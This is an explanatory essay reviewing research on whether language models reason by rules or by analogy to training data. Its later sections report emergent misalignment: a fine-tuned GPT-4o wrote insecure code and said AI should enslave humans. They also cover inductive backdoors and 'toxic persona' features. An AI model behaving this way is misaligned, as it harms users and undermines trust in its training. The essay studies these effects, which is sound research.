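In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied problems that take several steps, including multiplication and logic puzzles. They described each calculation as a graph of partial results. For 7 × 49, the first step is 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the last digit, 3, and a carry of 6. Adding the 6 to 7 × 4 = 28 gives 34, so the answer is 343. The calculation for 7 × 29 begins with the same step.

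"Faith and Fate" fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training data spelled out every step. Training long after it had mastered the familiar sizes, at a cost of $50,000 for one run, did not produce grokking, in which a model begins to generalise well after it has fit its training data.

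Dziri and colleagues then checked how often the partial calculations in each test problem had occurred in the training data. These calculations had occurred significantly more often for problems that the model got right. The researchers concluded that transformers match pieces of a problem with pieces from their training data, and called this "analogical pattern matching".

A network that composes rules but lacks some of them would show the same correlation, as GPT-2 did when it wrote out its working but had never seen certain digit sums. The decline on larger problems is also ambiguous, because a network that follows the right rule imperfectly would also do worse on them. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability 1 − ε, and wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, the whole calculation succeeds with probability of about (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step, that is 90%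 for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. Dziri and colleagues used this argument to show why transformers struggle with long problems.

In one study, models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from the training data, and 82.3% of their correct answers followed working that contained at least one error. A model that calculated its answer from the working would rarely be right after a wrong step, so these answers probably came from somewhere else. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised common products during pretraining.

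### The pull of common answers

If a network answers by analogy, common examples should also distort its answers to rare questions. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with tasks that have one correct answer, so how common the answer is should not matter. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

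GPT-4 did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when it was 12. It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

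This resembles the exemplar model that best matched GPT-J, in which frequent words counted for more. But a network could combine a rule with how likely each sentence is in general. Suppose the cipher letters favour the correct sentence over a more ordinary one by 1,000 to 1. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times as likely in general, the correct one still wins by 10 to 1, but at 10,000 times as likely, the ordinary one wins by 10 to 1. The network would then make mistakes that look like common text even though it had applied the rule to every letter.

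The difference between shifts of 12 and 13 is harder to explain by one general rule, because such a rule would work the same way for every shift. GPT-4 may instead have had a separate table of letter pairs for the shift of 13. Such a table would be a set of narrow rules rather than analogy, since it would work on any message.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They report that it was much better than earlier models at rare versions of tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, although it wrote far more text for the second letters. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap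 between rare and common tasks also returned when they made the tasks harder, for instance by asking it to sort words that all began with *i* into reverse alphabetical order.

The improvement is consistent with rule composition, because a chain of thought can break a rare task into common steps. McCoy and colleagues point out that the remaining effect of likely answers could come from how the model generates text or from how it chooses between possible chains of thought.

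### Far from every example

When an input resembles nothing in the training data, a network might give a confident but arbitrary answer. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that image and text models often drift towards a constant guess instead. This is the single answer that would give the lowest average error on the training data if the network had to ignore its input:

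*f** = argmin_*f* (1/*N*) Σᵢ L(*f*, *y*ᵢ).

Researchers trained networks on eight data sets and tested them on data that differed from the training data to varying degrees, such as distorted photographs or drawings of familiar objects. The easier it was to tell the new data from the training data, the closer the networks' answers came to a constant guess, which ignores the input and reflects how often each answer appeared in training. If 80% of the nouns in training took "a", for example, the constant guess would be 80% "a" and 20% "an".

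Kang and colleagues traced this to a weakening signal inside the networks. Unfamiliar inputs produced internal representations that matched the weights poorly, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. The answer then depended mostly on the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, these biases combined to give almost exactly the constant guess.

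Some forms of similarity-based analogy predict the same drift. A kernel machine predicts it if its kernel fades to zero with distance and it adds the constant guess to the vote. Nosofsky's formula predicts it only if the new item is about equally far from every stored example. With *c* = 1, the nearer of two examples at distances of 101 and 102 still gets 73% of the vote, the same as at distances of 1 and 2. But rules can also lead to the constant guess, because only the biases remain if none of a network's circuits detects its condition. The drift therefore shows that the network's learned features have stopped responding, but not whether the network used them for analogy or for rules.

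Developers can use this by making the constant guess cautious. Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same label would earn −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on the best constant guess will decline. The drift toward the constant guess did not occur with adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, so the method isn't foolproof.

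### Chains of thought outside the training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chain of thought lets a model combine familiar operations in new ways. They trained small language models from scratch on two operations. "Replace" changes each letter to the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result.

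The networks solved every problem whose pair of operations had appeared in training, but on new pairs they almost never got both the intermediate result and the answer right.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate result correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except replace, replace | replace, replace | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except move, move | move, move | 100% | 0.01% |
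| Only replace, move | move, replace | 0% | 100% |
| Only move, replace | replace, move | 0% | 100% |

According to Zhao and colleagues, the models fell back on the most similar pair of operations from training. When asked to replace twice, a model replaced once and then moved, turning APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN, when the correct answer is APPLE. When asked to move and then replace, a model did the two in the opposite order. This gave the wrong intermediate result but the right answer, because both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN.

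Similarity-based analogy predicts these mistakes. Similarly, models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

However, training on three of four possible pairs does little to make a network learn the operations separately. Only one pair is left out, as in the table of coloured shapes, where a model that could only add up familiar components got exclusive-or wrong. Storing three complete procedures may be easier than learning a general one. Li and Webb's transformers also relied on particular tokens until their training data was varied enough.

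The theorem that Zhao and colleagues offer in support says less than it seems to. It states that the expected error on new data is, with high probability, at most

training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows,

where *B* is the largest possible error and Δ measures how much the training and test data differ, from 0 to 1. If the test contains only pairs that were absent from training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, which is twice the largest possible error. The theorem therefore permits failure on new pairs but doesn't predict it.

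In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected that the task in Zhao and colleagues' paper required no reasoning. He argued that real reasoning models consider several approaches and change direction, whereas the models in the paper only carried out a fixed procedure. He also thought that a model with about 600,000 parameters was too small to tell us about large ones, and that people reason badly outside their own fields too. The objection about size is weaker now, because the current version of the paper reports similar trends in fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Although a fixed procedure is a poor test of reasoning, it is a good test of whether a model applies rules or relies on analogy, because the correct rule is known.

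Experiments with more varied data gave much better results. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on sequences of three operations, chosen from a set of five that included reversing a string and removing repeated symbols, and then tested it on longer sequences.

| Operations in the test | With written steps | Answer only |
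|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 30.2% |
| 7 | 88.9% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 5.1% |

The model could also use an operation that it had practised only in isolation, getting between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems right, depending on the operation. Similarly, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer that trained on problems of at most four steps and then solved problems of up to eleven.

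Liang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about errors. A chain can go wrong only if some step is the first to go wrong, so the error on the whole chain is at most the sum of the errors on its steps, multiplied by a constant that doesn't depend on the number of steps. This bound formalises the rule account's prediction that accuracy holds up as long as each step is familiar. It also explains why the working has to include everything the next step needs. When the working no longer listed the remaining operations and the current string, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

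Accuracy still fell more with length than independent errors would suggest. If each step had succeeded as often as in the three-step problems, the model would have solved about 98% of the nine-step problems, but it solved 79%. The steps must have become less reliable in longer problems, perhaps because the long list of operations was itself unfamiliar. As with the long sums that GPT-3.5 wrote out, the model could also perform each step by rule or by analogy.

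The greater variety of operations is a plausible reason this model succeeded where Zhao and colleagues' models failed, though neither experiment tests it. Pretraining alone can't be the reason, because Zhao and colleagues also saw the failures in larger pretrained models.

### New problems in 2026

A model cannot copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) discusses this result alongside much less favourable findings about how such models work. Some benchmarks also guard against copying by using new problems and keeping some of them private, including FrontierMath (a set of difficult mathematics problems) and ARC-AGI-2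 (a newer version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus).

If a model solves unfamiliar problems, it can't be relying on near copies of whole solutions. But its success is much weaker evidence against analogy between parts of solutions. The model could choose a technique by analogy, because it worked on a similar problem, and then carry it out by rule, as mathematicians often do.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta that reasoning models probably perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a human would, and that some earlier critical findings reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Both claims are still too vague for researchers to test against each other.

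Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of analogy-like visual puzzles by using shortcuts based on surface similarities. Reading a model's chain of thought may not reveal these shortcuts. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal task.

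*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) argues that no finite benchmark can show that a network has learned a compositional rule, because an imitation of the rule can pass every test and still fail on more complex inputs. It cites the language model T5, which learned to analyse nested phrases such as "the cat on the mat in the house" only up to the depth of nesting in its training data. Benchmarks can still provide evidence, however. If a model trained on three-step problems succeeds on nine-step ones, it is not using an imitation that only works up to three steps.

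A model's wrong answers could be better evidence of how it generalises than its scores. If its failed proofs tended to follow the published proof of a similar theorem past the point where that proof stopped applying, this would suggest that it was relying on analogy rather than composing rules.

### When narrow training spreads

Developers train models to behave well in a limited range of situations and rely on that behaviour in many others. How far that behaviour extends depends on what the model treats as similar, and narrow training can have broad effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

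According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the research (2026), GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time after the training. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% before. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it answered that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

Fine-tuning on harmless material can also change how a model behaves on unrelated inputs. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then responded as if it were the 19th century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

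The leading explanation for both results is that the model learns to represent different kinds of characters, or personas, from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning strengthens one of them. Similarity in words or topics can't explain either result, because questions about philosophy have little in common with code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature, a direction in the model's internal representations. Strengthening this feature made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, could also reverse the misalignment.

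A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model initially gives a 99% probability to a helpful persona and 1% to a malicious one. The malicious persona would insert insecure code in half of its answers, and the helpful one would do so by mistake in 1%. One example of insecure code is then 50 times as likely under the malicious persona, so it raises the malicious persona's probability to 34%. A second example raises it to 96%. This explains why answers to philosophical questions change too, since the same persona produces them, although fine-tuning doesn't actually perform this calculation.

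It also explains why the broad misbehaviour doesn't appear when the user in the training data asks for insecure code, an exception that a referee noted in the paper's peer review file. A helpful persona would comply with such a request too, so the examples favour neither persona.

Later work has tested whether the personas exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before making any model misaligned, and used random directions as a control. This makes it more likely that the personas are a cause of the misbehaviour and not just a by-product. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after fine-tuning. By strengthening single features, they made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They also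 searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

### Is a persona a form of similarity?

If the villain stories shape the misaligned answers, they are exemplars, and the persona explanation is a kind of analogy in which situations are similar when the same sort of person would be speaking in them. Old bird names and the telegraph are similar in this sense because both belong in 19th-century writing. But Vetter and colleagues linked the stories to the features without retraining a model on text that lacked the stories, so it is unclear whether the features depend on those stories in particular.

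The persona explanation also resembles rule composition, because a persona could act as a switch that determines which rules apply, like the circuit that detects English or French. It also somewhat resembles relational analogy, since insecure code is to a programming request as a call to enslave humans is to a philosophical question. If fine-tuning moved the model's representations of all prompts by the same amount in the same direction, these pairs would form a parallelogram.

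Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that fine-tuning shifted the representations of training prompts and unrelated test prompts in fairly similar ways, as we would expect if it moved them in a shared direction. But the models were more misaligned on some questions than others. The shifts were also more alike when the two sets' representations overlapped more, which suggests that similarity between prompts still plays a part. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that the overlap caused the misalignment to spread.

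The accounts lead to different predictions about where trained behaviour stops. Suppose developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests in ordinary conversation. If it generalises by similarity of topic or wording, it should refuse less often as requests look less like those in training, for example when they are in code or a rare language. If it has learned a rule about danger, it should refuse wherever it recognises the danger. If the training strengthened a careful persona, refusals should extend to unfamiliar subjects while that persona is active, but stop when the prompt brings out another character, such as a villain in a story, even if the request is familiar.

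The persona account does not clearly predict what a model will do when the pretraining text gives little indication of how a careful character would act. It also assumes that the personas survive fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep personas apart. To test this, it proposes training a model on harmful data while preserving its answers to questionnaires in the voices of different personas. If the assistant still became more harmful, a change of persona would be enough to explain the misbehaviour.

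Researchers could separate the effects of topic and persona by changing one at a time. They could put a dangerous request on a familiar topic in both an ordinary conversation and a villain's dialogue, then do the same with requests on unfamiliar topics. Fewer refusals in the villain's dialogue would support the persona account, while fewer refusals on unfamiliar topics would support the account based on similarity between topics. Both conversations would need to be about equally close in wording to the training conversations, because otherwise changing the speaker would also change surface similarity.
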